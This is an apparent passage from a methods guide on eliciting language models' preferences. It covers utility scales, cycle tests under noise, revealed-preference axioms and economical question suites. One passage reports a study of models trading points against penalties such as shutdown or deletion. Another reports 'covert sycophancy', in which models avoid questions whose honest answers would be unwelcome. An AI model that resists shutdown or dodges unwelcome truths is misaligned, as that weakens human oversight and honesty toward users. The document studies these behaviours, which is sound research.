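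To find the switching point, the evaluator starts at *p* = 0.5 and halves the remaining range after each answer, so five questions narrow it to a width of 1/32. Once the evaluator knows the best and worst of six options, measuring the other four takes 20 questions. If the answers vary, the evaluator can repeat questions near the switching point and look for the probability at which the model takes the gamble half the time. Asking the model to name this probability would be quicker, but models' choices between gambles can be inconsistent with the values they put on them (discussed in a later section).

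As Buchanan and Foster note, under expected utility theory the evaluator can still shift or stretch the whole scale. A utility of 0.8 means that an option is 80% of the way from a model's worst option to its best so, like the utility gaps in an earlier section, it can't be compared between models.

### Whether language models satisfy expected utility

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models on the four axioms required for the rule that a gamble is worth its average utility. The model must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must be transitive. They must also be continuous, which means that when the model ranks three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Finally, they must satisfy independence, which means that mixing the same third outcome, with the same probability, into two gambles does not change which one the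 model prefers.

An evaluator can check the rule with one more gamble. Suppose troubleshooting has a measured utility of 0.8 and recommending a product has 0.4, on a scale where sorting is 0 and explaining is 1. If the model must choose between recommending a product for certain and a gamble between troubleshooting and sorting, its choice should switch when the probability of troubleshooting passes 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A switching point far from 0.5 would mean that the measured numbers aren't utilities in the required sense.

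The evidence on language models is encouraging but limited. Mazeika and colleagues estimated utilities for gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and compared them with the average utility of the outcomes. The gap was smaller for more capable models, including when the gamble depended on an event whose probability the model had to judge for itself, such as a party winning an election. But the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and they estimated the utilities with Thurstone's model, so the result depends on an assumption about noise. A smaller average error doesn't show that any particular model satisfies independence.

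*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models chose a gamble over a guaranteed amount. In the basic version of the experiment, six of the seven models took the gamble at least 83% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 11% of the time when it had the lower. GPT-4o mini, the exception, took 54% of the gambles with the lower expected value. When the expected values were equal, the other six took the gamble only 14% to 38% of the time. This caution is compatible with maximizing expected utility, because an extra dollar can be worth less to someone who already has more.

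The results also depended on the experimental setup. Kimi K2.5 took 10% of the worse gambles in the basic version but 26% in another. A model can also do well on gambles over money by multiplying amounts by probabilities. A gamble between two tasks, such as explaining and sorting, has no amounts to multiply, so good results with money may not carry over to tasks.

People often violate expected utility theory too. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) had 308 people choose from 15 menus of lotteries, five times each. Only about a fifth made choices consistent with expected utility throughout, although 40% did in the last round.

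When a model fails the test, it can be hard to tell which axiom is wrong. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires the same preference in both choices. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi kept independence and explained this pattern by allowing some options to be incomparable.

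If the problem is incomparability, the model may have no preference across a range of probabilities, rather than switching at a single point. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe experiments that measure such a range in people by adding an "unsure" answer to a list of choices between a lottery and rising amounts of cash. An evaluator could do the same with tasks. If the model always takes the gamble at probabilities above 0.9, always refuses it below 0.6 and answers "unsure" in between, the evaluator should report that range rather than a utility of 0.75.

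## Testing whether the choices follow any ranking

An evaluator can fit utilities to almost any set of answers, even random ones, so they should check whether the choices follow a ranking before relying on the fitted numbers. The usual sign that they don't is a cycle, such as picking explaining over troubleshooting, troubleshooting over sorting, and sorting over explaining. Cycles are easy to count, but some suites can't reveal any, and a model that does have a ranking can produce many by chance.

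### Why the comparison graph needs loops

The smallest suite for fitting utilities to six options has five pairs, arranged in a chain, a star or some other shape without loops. A cycle is a loop in the comparison graph where every choice points the same way round, so these five pairs can't produce one. At least one ranking will agree with all five answers, whatever they are, so even a model that answers at random will always pass a test for cycles.

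A sixth pair closes a loop, but long loops are poor tests because even random answers rarely produce a cycle in them. In a loop of six pairs, random answers produce a cycle only when all six point the same way round, which happens 2 times in 64, or about 3% of the time. In a loop of three pairs, this happens 2 times in 8, or 25% of the time.

When a suite includes every pair of options, the evaluator only has to check groups of three for cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to one of three options.

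With *n* options and one answer per pair, there are 2^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2) possible patterns of answers, and *n*! of them match a ranking. This gives the chance that random answers contain no cycle:

| Options | Pairs | Groups of three | Random answers with no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 21 | 35 | 0.24% |

A test's power is the chance that it detects a failure. Against random answers, this test has a power of 25% with three options and almost 98% with six. So three times in four, random answers among three options contain no cycles and pass the test. Evaluators who report a pass should also report how often random answers would pass the same suite.

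The test is less likely to detect inconsistency in a model that is mostly consistent. If only one group of three options produces a cycle, the suite must include all three of its pairs to detect it. Dropping a single pair from the fifteen leaves four of the twenty groups untested. An adaptive suite also leaves groups untested when it skips pairs.

### Cycles caused by noise

Suppose a model ranks A above B above C and follows this ranking with probability *q* on each pair, independently. With one answer per pair, a cycle appears in two cases. Either the model goes against its ranking only on the pair {A, C}, or it follows its ranking only on that pair. The total probability is

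*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *q*)² = *q*(1 − *q*)

At *q* = 0.6 this is 24%, while coin flips give 25%, so the cycle rate hardly distinguishes a model with a weakly followed ranking from one with no ranking. Repeating each pair and taking the majority answer reduces the problem:

| How often the model follows its ranking | Cycles, one answer per pair | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
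| 50% (coin flips) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 24% | 22% | 17% |
| 70% | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |

The effect is larger when the evaluator requires a whole suite to contain no cycles. With six options and one answer for each of the fifteen pairs, a model that follows its ranking 90% of the time passes only 37% of the time. Taking the majority of five answers for each pair raises this to 92%. Random answers still pass 2.2% of the time, because their majority is equally likely to favor either option in a pair.

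The cycle rate also depends on how far apart the options are in utility. Under Bradley-Terry, three options spaced 1 unit apart produce a cycle 13% of the time with one answer per pair. Three options spaced 3 units apart do so only 0.4% of the time, although the noise is the same. An evaluator can therefore get a low cycle rate by choosing options with very different utilities, and rates from different sets of options aren't directly comparable.

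A better test compares the observed cycles with a stated null hypothesis, which is the explanation that the test tries to reject. If the null hypothesis is a single ranking with Bradley-Terry noise, the evaluator can test it in four steps:

1. Fit utilities to the model's answers.
2. Use them to simulate the whole suite many times, with the same pairs and the same number of repeats.
3. Count the cycles in each simulation.
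4. Find how often the simulations contain at least as many cycles as the model's answers.

For six options spaced 1 unit apart, with one answer per pair, simulations of the fitted Bradley-Terry model would average about one cycle among the twenty groups of three, while coin flips would average five. A single cycle would therefore be no evidence against a ranking. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines models' choices between films, uses both comparisons and keeps the original pairs and the number of answers to each in its simulations.

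### Different meanings of following a ranking

Once the evaluator has a choice frequency for each pair, there are several hypotheses to choose from. Each of them places a condition on any three options *x*, *y* and *z*:

| Hypothesis | Condition |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time | If *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z* at least 50% of the time, *x* beats *z* at least 50% of the time |
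| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | The same, and the better option in every pair wins at least 90% of the time |
| One ranking, with independent and equally spread noise | If *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z* at least 50% of the time, *x* beats *z* at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies |
| A mixture of rankings | P(*x* over *y*) + P(*y* over *z*) − P(*x* over *z*) is never above 1, however the options are labelled |

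Choices can satisfy the first condition and fail the last. Suppose *x* always beats *y*, *y* always beats *z*, and *x* beats *z* half the time. The ranking *xyz* matches the choices at least half the time on every pair. But no mixture of rankings produces these frequencies, because every ranking in the mixture would have to put *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, and therefore *x* above *z*.

Conversely, the majority choices can form a cycle even when every answer comes from a ranking. If a model follows the rankings *xyz*, *yzx* and *zxy* a third of the time each, then *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*, each 67% of the time. More repeats would only confirm this cycle. A stable cycle therefore rules out a single ranking but not a mixture of rankings.

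*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested all of these hypotheses except the one about equally spread noise. The researchers showed five models two short descriptions of moral violations, such as one of loyalty and one of fairness, and asked which was worse. Seven kinds of violation gave 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of descriptions and presented each pair in both orders, which produced 60 complete sets of choices across the five models. They read the answer probabilities from the first token, so sampling noise can't explain the failures.

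In 60% of the sets, the choices fitted a single ranking that the model followed at least half the time in each pair. Only 13% met the 90% standard, and 22% fitted a mixture of rankings. The 60% is well above chance, since random answers to 21 pairs would fit a ranking only 0.24% of the time. The 50% test is strict, because moving one pair from 51% to 49% can create a cycle, so some of the failures may be near-ties. In 8 of 30 cases, swapping the order of the descriptions changed whether the choices passed the 50% test.

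When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models passed both the first test and the mixture test. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on average, although none of its twelve sets had passed it separately. Averaging tends to pull frequencies that disagree towards 50%, and any three pairs with frequencies between one third and two thirds automatically satisfy the mixture condition. Averaging the two orders of the same pair is a sensible way to reduce position bias, but averaging over different descriptions combines choices between different options. An evaluator should therefore average the orders first, then test each set of descriptions separately.

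*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests whether models' choices follow one ranking with independent, equally spread noise. It measures how far the choices of seven open-weight models violate a single ranking, compares this with what such noise would produce, and rejects the hypothesis in nearly all cases. Significant violations remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one presentation order at a time. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

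Some options appeared in more violations than others. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of American cities, 13.8% of the groups of three that included Denver violated the condition, compared with 5.7% of all groups. The fitted mixture put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight. This pattern suggests that the model had confused knowledge of Denver rather than competing values. Evaluators should check which options appear in the violations before deciding what caused them.

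The paper's explanation is that models switch between several rankings, and its mixture model predicted unseen pairs at least as well as single-ranking models in most cases. But the choices could still follow a single ranking if the noise differs between options. In Thurstone's model, suppose three options have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 8, 0.5 and 0.5. The first beats the second 63% of the time, the second beats the third 84%, and the first beats the third 75%. The condition requires at least 84% for the last pair, so these choices fail it even though they follow one order throughout. The paper acknowledges that its data can't distinguish a mixture from correlated noise.

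### What menus of three add to the test

Loops of pairs test transitivity. To test whether a third option changes a choice, the evaluator needs both a pair and a menu of three that contains it. Economists cover both tests with the idea of revealed preference. Picking *x* from a menu that also contains *y* reveals a preference for *x* over *y*. Two axioms then say what consistent choices look like:

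- **The weak axiom:** if one choice reveals a preference for *x* over *y*, no other choice reveals a preference for *y* over *x*.
- **The strong axiom:** the revealed preferences never form a cycle of any length.

If a suite offers each pair once and no larger menus, the model's choices can't violate the weak axiom, because only one menu contains any two given options *x* and *y*. The choices can still violate the strong axiom by forming a cycle.

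The weak axiom guarantees a ranking if the suite contains every pair and every menu of three. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1959 that it does so when the suite contains every menu, and Amartya Sen showed in 1971 that pairs and triples are enough. Suppose a model picks one option from each menu, and its choices from pairs form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Whichever option it picks from {A, B, C}, it picked one of the other two over that option in a pair, which violates the weak axiom. Choices that satisfy the axiom therefore can't contain a cycle of three, and without one the pairs give a complete ranking. The axiom also requires the model to pick the highest-ranked option from each menu of three.

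For the six options in the running example, this takes 15 pairs and 20 triples. An evaluator who omits some triples can still test the strong axiom on the menus in the suite.

These axioms apply to definite choices. If answers vary between trials, a menu of three can instead test whether they fit a mixture of rankings. Under any such mixture, adding an option to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Suppose a model picks troubleshooting over sorting in 50% of trials, but in 60% once explaining is also available. If the difference is too large to be sampling error, no mixture of rankings fits. This condition is weaker than independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the commuter who treats the two buses as equivalent satisfies it.

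PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for a software package, describes a test of this kind on GPT-4o-mini. The model chose among actions in workplace scenarios, such as rejecting a job applicant, putting them on hold or arranging a phone screen. Each case had five possible actions, and the test offered the model all ten pairs and five of the ten triples. At a temperature of zero, the choices satisfied the strong axiom in 74% of job-screening cases and 92% of cases about responding to system alerts. Random choices from those fifteen menus would satisfy it about 0.05% of the time.

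Across the five scenarios, adding a third option reversed an earlier choice 37 times, including 15 times in job screening. In one case the model preferred a phone screen to putting the applicant on hold, but chose to hold once automatic rejection was also an option. PrefGraph attributes this to a compromise effect, in which the model shifts towards the middle option. When the researchers asked about each menu 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, only 8% to 12% of menus produced mixed answers. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain most of the reversals, though the results cover only one small model.

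### Coherence and capability

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models produced fewer cycles. They presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and asked most questions ten times. For the largest of their 23 models, fewer than 1% of sampled groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips, so these models' choices were close to transitive on the outcomes tested.

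The cause of the improvement is less clear. The larger models also chose more decisively, and less noise means fewer cycles even if the underlying ranking is no more orderly. If a model goes from following its ranking 90% of the time to 99%, its cycle rate falls from 9% to 1%. The outcomes also ranged in importance from receiving a pet parrot to saving a child from a terminal illness, and such large differences make cycles rarer. Comparing each model's cycles with simulations from its own fitted utilities would help show whether anything besides noise had changed.

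Wang and colleagues found a similar trend in tasks that models had to carry out. Across 20 models choosing which of two questions to answer, the correlation between capability and the cycle rate was −0.67. Preference strength also rose with capability, so lower noise could again explain part of the trend.

Position bias could explain another part. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the two options and counted cycles in the raw choices, so a model that always picks the first option produces cycles as often as random choice would. When they excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For professional tasks it was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with the 13 remaining models. They argue that cycles caused by position bias are incoherent too. That is reasonable for describing how a model behaves, but an evaluator who wants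 to know whether a ranking exists beneath the bias should correct for position before counting cycles.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) reached a much more negative conclusion with a different test in *Beyond Mimicry*. They told eight models to maximise their points in a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or reduced computing power, on a scale from 0 to 10. In a sixth, choosing 2 also earned free time. They asked each question 50 times at each level and examined how the choices changed as the stakes rose.

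Of the 48 combinations of model and version, 5 (10.4%) met Mikaelson and colleagues' standard for coherent preferences. Another 17 showed a weak trade-off, and 26 (54.2%) showed none. A model that shows no trade-off may still have coherent preferences. Claude Opus 4.1's choices didn't change with the stakes in four of the six versions, and Mikaelson and colleagues note that Claude models were reluctant to give up points. A model that always takes the points may rank them above avoiding the stated consequence, or may be following the instruction to maximise them.

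Noise could also have lowered the number of coherent results. The study counted a result as coherent only if the frequency of the main choice never reversed direction across the eleven levels. Suppose a model's true probability of taking the points falls evenly from 90% to 10%. With 50 answers per level, sampling error would produce at least one reversal more than 80% of the time, and the study would then classify the trade-off as weak at best. It classified GPT-4o's response to capability restrictions as weak even though the frequency of the main choice varied by 90 percentage points. A test that compared the reversals with the number expected from sampling error would avoid this problem.

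Hung points out that the two studies used different models, outcomes and question formats, so their disagreement can't be traced to any one cause. The studies also measured different properties. A model that always takes the points could still rank 500 outcomes without a cycle, and would then count as coherent in one study and as showing no trade-off in the other.

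## Building a small suite that covers many options

Repeats, loops and reversed orders all add questions, and combining them multiplies the total. The procedure in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* covers every pair of options in every wording and both orders, several times each. With 100 options, three wordings and five repeats, it would need 148,500 answers. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked a single model, GPT-5.1, about every pair of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times per pair, which took 102,960 calls.

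An evaluator can avoid most of these questions by picking pairs whose answers are hard to predict, sampling pairs from categories, or scoring the options' attributes instead of the options themselves. The table compares Autenrieth's complete design with designs that leave out most pairs.

| Study | Options | Pairs asked | Share of all pairs | Answers per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autenrieth | 144 scenarios | 10,296 | 100% | 10 |
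| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 outcomes | 8,965 | 7.2% | 20 |
| Wang and colleagues, questions | 200 questions | 900 | 4.5% | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, professional tasks | 180 tasks | 720 | 4.5% | 1 |

### Choosing pairs as the answers come in

Lopsided pairs reveal little, so an evaluator can fit utilities to a first set of answers and then ask about the pairs the fit can't predict. Researchers call this active learning. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, describes its use with people, where each new comparison is meant to be as informative as possible. Anthropic's Swiss tournament uses the same idea by matching tasks with similar results.

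Mazeika and colleagues used the following procedure for their 500 outcomes:

1. Compare each outcome with two others at random, which takes 500 pairs.
2. Fit Thurstone's model to the answers.
3. List the pairs not yet asked. Keep those in the closest 10% by fitted average whose outcomes are also in the lowest 20% by number of comparisons so far.
4. Ask about 500 of these pairs, picked at random. If too few qualify, loosen both limits, and fill any remaining places with random pairs.
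5. Refit the model and return to step 3, for 17 rounds.

At 20 answers per pair, that makes about 179,000 answers per model, compared with 2.5 million for all 124,750 pairs.

The limit on earlier comparisons stops the procedure from using all its questions on a crowded part of the ranking. Unlike binary insertion, the procedure can also correct its mistakes. If an early fit places an option too high, the option loses most of its next comparisons and the next fit moves it down.

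In the first step, every outcome has exactly two partners, so the comparison graph consists of one or more separate rings. With 500 outcomes, the chance of a single ring is only about 8%. The first fit therefore usually can't be used to compare outcomes in different rings reliably, though later rounds link the rings. An evaluator can avoid this problem by putting the outcomes in random order and comparing each with the next, and the last with the first, which also takes 500 pairs.

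Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities by using them to predict the majority choice on random pairs left out of the fit. The predictions were right for 92.0% of pairs with GPT-4o and 50.3% with a simulated model that answered at random. Autenrieth reports 92.79% for GPT-5.1, but this figure appears to come from the same pairs used in the fit, so it is a weaker test.

How much active selection saves is less clear. Mazeika and colleagues report that it gave higher accuracy than the same number of random pairs, but they don't report how much higher. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, teaching material from Stanford, says that well-chosen comparisons can save 80% of annotation costs. The saving must depend on the options, because if they all have similar utilities, there are no pairs with a clear favorite to avoid.

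### Cycle rates on selected pairs

When a suite selects close pairs, its cycle rate partly reflects how close the options are. Suppose 500 options have utilities spread evenly over 10 units, and a model answers each pair once with Bradley-Terry noise. About 4% of all groups of three would form a cycle. The closest 10% of pairs are within about 25 places of each other, or half a unit. If all three pairs in a group are that close, they form a cycle about 24% of the time, close to the 25% expected from coin flips.

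Mazeika and colleagues measured cycles by drawing groups of three outcomes from their preference graph. If this graph contained only the selected pairs, the cycle rates mostly describe close outcomes and probably overstate how often cycles occur among all 500 outcomes, which would make the largest models' low rates more impressive. But the procedure also selects different pairs for each model, so some of the difference between two models' cycle rates could come from the different pairs.

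Few groups of three are available for such a test anyway. If the 8,965 pairs were chosen at random, only about 7,700 of the 20.7 million possible groups would have all three pairs in the graph. An evaluator who wants a cycle rate for the whole set of options should draw some groups at random and ask about all three pairs in each, including pairs that look lopsided.

If the fit predicts with high confidence how the model would answer a pair it was never asked about, the evaluator can add that answer to the data and refit as an optional last step. These predicted answers agree with the fitted ranking by construction, so including them in a cycle rate or an accuracy figure would make the model look more consistent than its real choices were.

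### Sampling by category

Wang and colleagues fixed their pairs in advance. They sorted 200 questions into ten categories of 20, such as concept explanation and relationship advice, and numbered the questions in each category from 1 to 20. They compared each question only with the questions in other categories that had the same number. Each number is shared by ten questions, which make 45 pairs, so the 20 numbers give 900 of the 19,900 possible pairs. They paired professional tasks the same way, using 20 tasks from each of nine sectors of the economy, which gives 720 of 16,110 possible pairs.

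This design splits the questions into 20 unconnected groups of ten, as Wang and colleagues confirm in an appendix. The suite includes every pair within a group but no pair across groups, and no pair contains two questions from the same category. The professional tasks form 20 unconnected groups of nine.

The choices still identify how the categories compare. Each group contains one question from every category, so adding a constant to all the utilities in a group raises every category's average by the same amount. The differences between the averages don't change. The choices don't identify how a question in one group compares with a question in another, as a small example with two groups and three categories shows:

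| | Explanation | Troubleshooting | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, true utility | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Group 2, true utility | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Group 1, fitted utility | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Group 2, fitted utility | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The fitted gaps between categories are correct, but the fit gives the two explanation questions equal utilities even though the model would pick the first 73% of the time. It also puts troubleshooting in group 1 one unit below explanation in group 2, when their true utilities are equal.

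These errors come from the penalty on large utilities that Wang and colleagues added to the Bradley-Terry fit. The choices don't determine what constant to add to each group's utilities, so the penalty determines it by making every group average zero. Any penalty weight above zero has this effect, so trying other weights would not reveal the problem.

How much this matters depends on how the questions were numbered. If the numbering was arbitrary, the groups should have similar averages, and setting them equal is a reasonable guess. If questions within a category vary with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the averages of two groups of ten would typically differ by about 0.45 units. A ranking of all 200 questions would then be distorted but not meaningless, though it would still rest partly on the assumption of equal averages, which none of the choices tested.

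Connecting the 20 groups takes at least 19 more pairs, since each pair can join only two groups. These pairs identify the gaps between groups but may not measure them well. With 20 answers per linking pair, or 380 in all, the standard error across one link is at least 0.45, which is no better than the error from assuming equal averages in the example above. An evaluator should therefore use more links than the minimum or arrange the original pairs differently.

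The second solution needs no extra pairs. For every two categories, the evaluator can match the 20 questions in one with the 20 in the other at random, drawing a new matching each time. This still gives 900 pairs, and each question is still paired with one from every other category, but the graph is almost certain to be connected. The drawback is that only about 120 groups of three questions would all be paired with one another and so could be checked for cycles, compared with 2,400 in Wang and colleagues' design. If the evaluator cares about both cycles and individual questions, it is better to keep the matched groups and add links between them.

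Individual scores would be imprecise even in a connected design of this size. With one answer per pair, the gap between two questions in the same group has a standard error of at least 0.89. Averaging over 20 groups reduces the standard error of the gap between two categories to about 0.20 at best. Wang and colleagues' data are therefore much better for comparing categories than for comparing questions.

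### What the models preferred

Wang and colleagues report their scores in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. One unit of Bradley-Terry utility is about 174 points. The top and bottom categories were typically more than 600 points apart, far more than sampling error could explain. At a gap of 600 points, the model has a 97% chance of choosing the higher category.

"Leisure" was the top category for nearly all of the 20 models. To create this category, Wang and colleagues let models write about whatever they liked, then had Llama 3.3 70B write a question that might have prompted each piece. Concept explanation and troubleshooting ranked next, while recommendations and ethical judgements scored far below average for all 20 models.

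Among professional tasks, the models favoured professional, scientific and technical services. They tended to avoid real estate, retail, and finance and insurance. The models agreed less about the nine sectors (median rank correlation between two models of 0.53) than about the ten categories of question (0.79).

A separate experiment tested whether models avoid tedious work. Models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Some tasks were tedious, like sorting or converting temperatures, and others were creative, like writing metaphors. At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This difference grew with capability among the nine models that always reason before answering (a correlation of 0.83). The trend was weaker among the nine that don't reason (0.58) and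 could have been due to chance.

The tedium result is easier to interpret than the preference for leisure, because the two options in each tedium choice differ only in length. Leisure questions differ from the others in several ways. A language model wrote them, they tend to concern abstract topics, and few ask for practical help. Wang and colleagues varied the length and grammar of the questions to make them resemble real ones, but the models may still have responded to the style. An evaluator could separate the effect of style from the effect of content by adding abstract questions written by people and practical questions written by a model.

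### Scoring attributes instead of options

The evaluator can also describe each option by its attributes and estimate a score for each attribute. An option's utility is then the sum of its attributes' scores. Unlike the ideal-point method, this lets the evaluator choose all the questions in advance.

Wang and colleagues did this with 514 questions. They labelled each question on 15 attributes, such as how helpful an answer could be, with two to four levels per attribute. Fitting utilities from these attributes takes only 33 free numbers, compared with 513 for fitting a separate utility to each question. Because the same attributes occur in many groups, the fitted utilities can also be compared across groups that no pair connects. The same fit predicts the utility of any new question that someone has labelled.

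Some of the largest effects, averaged over models, were:

| Attribute of the question | Effect in Elo points | How often a model would pick it over a question that differs only in this attribute |
|---|---|---|
| High potential for a helpful answer, compared with low | +204 | 76% |
| High risk of a harmful answer, compared with none | −120 | 33% |
| Honest answer likely to be unwelcome, compared with unlikely | −310 | 14% |
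| Explicit obscenity, compared with none | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call the third effect covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids such questions never has to tell the user something unpleasant. The last column assumes that the attributes can vary separately, but in real questions they often occur together. Questions with unwelcome answers may also be more personal or more likely to cause harm, and when the data rarely separate these attributes, it is hard to estimate the effect of each one.

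When two attributes overlap like this, with a correlation of *r* across the comparisons, the standard error of each one's effect grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − *r*²). The increase is only 15% at a correlation of 0.5, but at 0.9 the standard error more than doubles, and the evaluator needs about five times as many answers to compensate. If two attributes always occur together, the evaluator can't separate their effects with any number of answers. An attribute that the evaluator left out can also distort the results without affecting the standard errors, because its effect is counted toward whichever listed attributes accompany it.

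Wang and colleagues started with 22 attributes and dropped those that overlapped strongly with others or had nearly the same label on every question. They also wrote 260 questions to cover missing combinations of attributes. Even so, they caution that unlabelled features could be driving the preferences they found.

Labelling is a further source of error. The 20 models also labelled the questions, and their agreement averaged 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. It ranged from 0.30 for whether a question is ambiguous to 0.82 for obscenity. Wang and colleagues estimated each model's preferences once with its own labels and once with the most common label across all 20 models. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.64.

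Obscenity was one of the attributes on which the two sets differed most, even though the models agreed so well about it. This is probably because 94% of its labels were "none", so the effect depends on a small number of questions, and disagreement about a few of them can change it a lot.

The main results use each model's own labels. Wang and colleagues argue that this strengthens the case, because a model strongly avoids questions that it regards as obscene or uncomfortable, even when other models disagree. But whatever leads a model to avoid a question might also lead it to label the question uncomfortable, in which case the label partly restates the choice. Labels from other models or from people don't have this problem, so the evaluator should report results with both kinds of labels and treat an effect as well supported only if it appears in both.

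The best protection against overlapping attributes is to change one attribute and keep the rest of the option the same, as the tedium experiment does with length. Autenrieth's scenarios come close to this. A panel of experts produced 48 principles of teaching, and each principle has one scenario that follows it, one that is neutral and one that goes against it. For one principle, the AI shows a learner several examples and asks what pattern they share, while in the contrasting scenario it states the rule first. The wording still differs in other ways, so several scenarios per version would be safer. Including versions that go against a principle also creates many easy choices, which helps explain why 99.78% of Autenrieth's sampled groups of three contained no cycle.

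To test whether attribute scores cover options outside the suite, the evaluator should leave some options out of the fit completely and predict the choices that involve them. Leaving out only some of each option's pairs is an easier test, because the fit has already used other choices about the same option.

### A plan for 100 options and 2,000 answers

Under Mazeika and colleagues' formula, 100 options would need about 1,330 pairs and, at 20 answers each, 26,600 answers. An evaluator who can collect only 2,000 answers has to ask about most pairs just once in each order. The plan below is to divide 1,000 questions among five purposes, then ask each question again with the options reversed.

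| Share | Answers | What it buys | Sign that it was too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking pairs | 200 | One scale for all 100 options | Some gaps have much larger standard errors than others, or change with the penalty |
| Close pairs | 300 | The order of options with similar utilities | Many neighbours still swap places in the last refit |
| Loops | 75 | A test for cycles across the whole range | Simulated random answers often pass the test |
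| Repeats | 275 | A measure of how much answers to the same question vary | The repeated pairs fit both steady and random choices |
| Held-out menus | 150 | A test of predictions on new pairs | The margin of error on accuracy is too wide to show whether the fit is good |
| Reversed orders | 1,000 | Scores that don't depend on which option came first | Allowing for position in the fit changes the ranking |

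The evaluator can carry out the plan in this order:

1. Arrange the options in a ring in random order and ask about each neighbouring pair. Shuffle them and do it again. These 200 pairs connect all the options and give each one about four partners.
2. Draw five random groups of six options and ask about all 15 pairs in each. These 75 pairs contain 100 groups of three.
3. Draw 150 of the remaining pairs at random as the held-out menus, and keep them out of every fit.
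4. Fit utilities to the answers from the first two steps. Ask about 100 new pairs of options with close utilities and few comparisons, then refit. Do this three times.
5. Ask each of the 75 loop pairs twice more, and 25 of the close pairs five times more.

Counting the reversed orders, each loop pair gets six answers and each of the 25 close pairs gets twelve. If a loop pair splits three to three, neither option wins, and the groups that contain that pair can't count as cycles. The simulations used for comparison should treat ties the same way.

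The repeats show whether the noise in the fit comes from randomness in the model's answers. Suppose the fit predicts that a model will pick one option 60% of the time, but the model picks it in all twelve trials. That would happen only about 0.2% of the time if the prediction were right. If this happens on several pairs, the model has a steady preference that the fitted utilities fail to capture, and the size of the utility gaps is weak evidence of how strong that preference is. The evaluator should then use fewer questions for repeats and more for new pairs.

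The fit excludes the held-out menus, which leaves 1,700 answers. At best, with options of nearly equal utility and answers spread evenly over all pairs, the gap between two options would have a standard error of about 0.48, and in practice it will be larger. The plan therefore can't reliably order two options less than about 1 unit apart, meaning pairs where the model picks the higher-utility option less than about 73% of the time. It can still sort the options into broad tiers. If they form ten categories of ten, it can also measure the gap between two category averages with a standard error of about 0.15 at best.

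Research on a related problem suggests that leaving out most comparisons need not change a ranking much. Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, scored the outputs of 30 AI configurations on 200 summarisation items. A third of the possible scores gave almost the same ranking of the configurations as the full data (rank correlation 0.97). Robertson kept at least three scores for every configuration and every item, and required the kept scores to link them all in one connected graph. The result doesn't carry over directly to preferences, because each of Robertson's scores averages many judgements, while most pairs in this plan get two answers.

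The held-out menus show whether the utilities predict new choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) requires 85% accuracy on held-out pairs before using a fit, and all 28 of its fits passed. A fixed threshold can be misleading because the best possible accuracy depends on how far apart the options are. Under Bradley-Terry noise, even the true utilities would predict only 88% of single answers if they were spread evenly over 10 units, and 75% if spread over 4. A better standard is the accuracy that the fitted utilities achieve on answers simulated from them. The margin of error around 85% accuracy is about six percentage points with 150 held-out pairs and eleven with 40.

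*brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a different check. It randomly splits the data into 90% for fitting and 10% for testing, and repeats this 50 times to get a range for the accuracy. This uses every answer for both purposes, but in an active design it would test the fit mostly on close pairs, a problem that keeping a separate random sample avoids. The evaluator must also hold out all the answers to a pair together, or the data used for fitting will include the model's choices on the test pairs.

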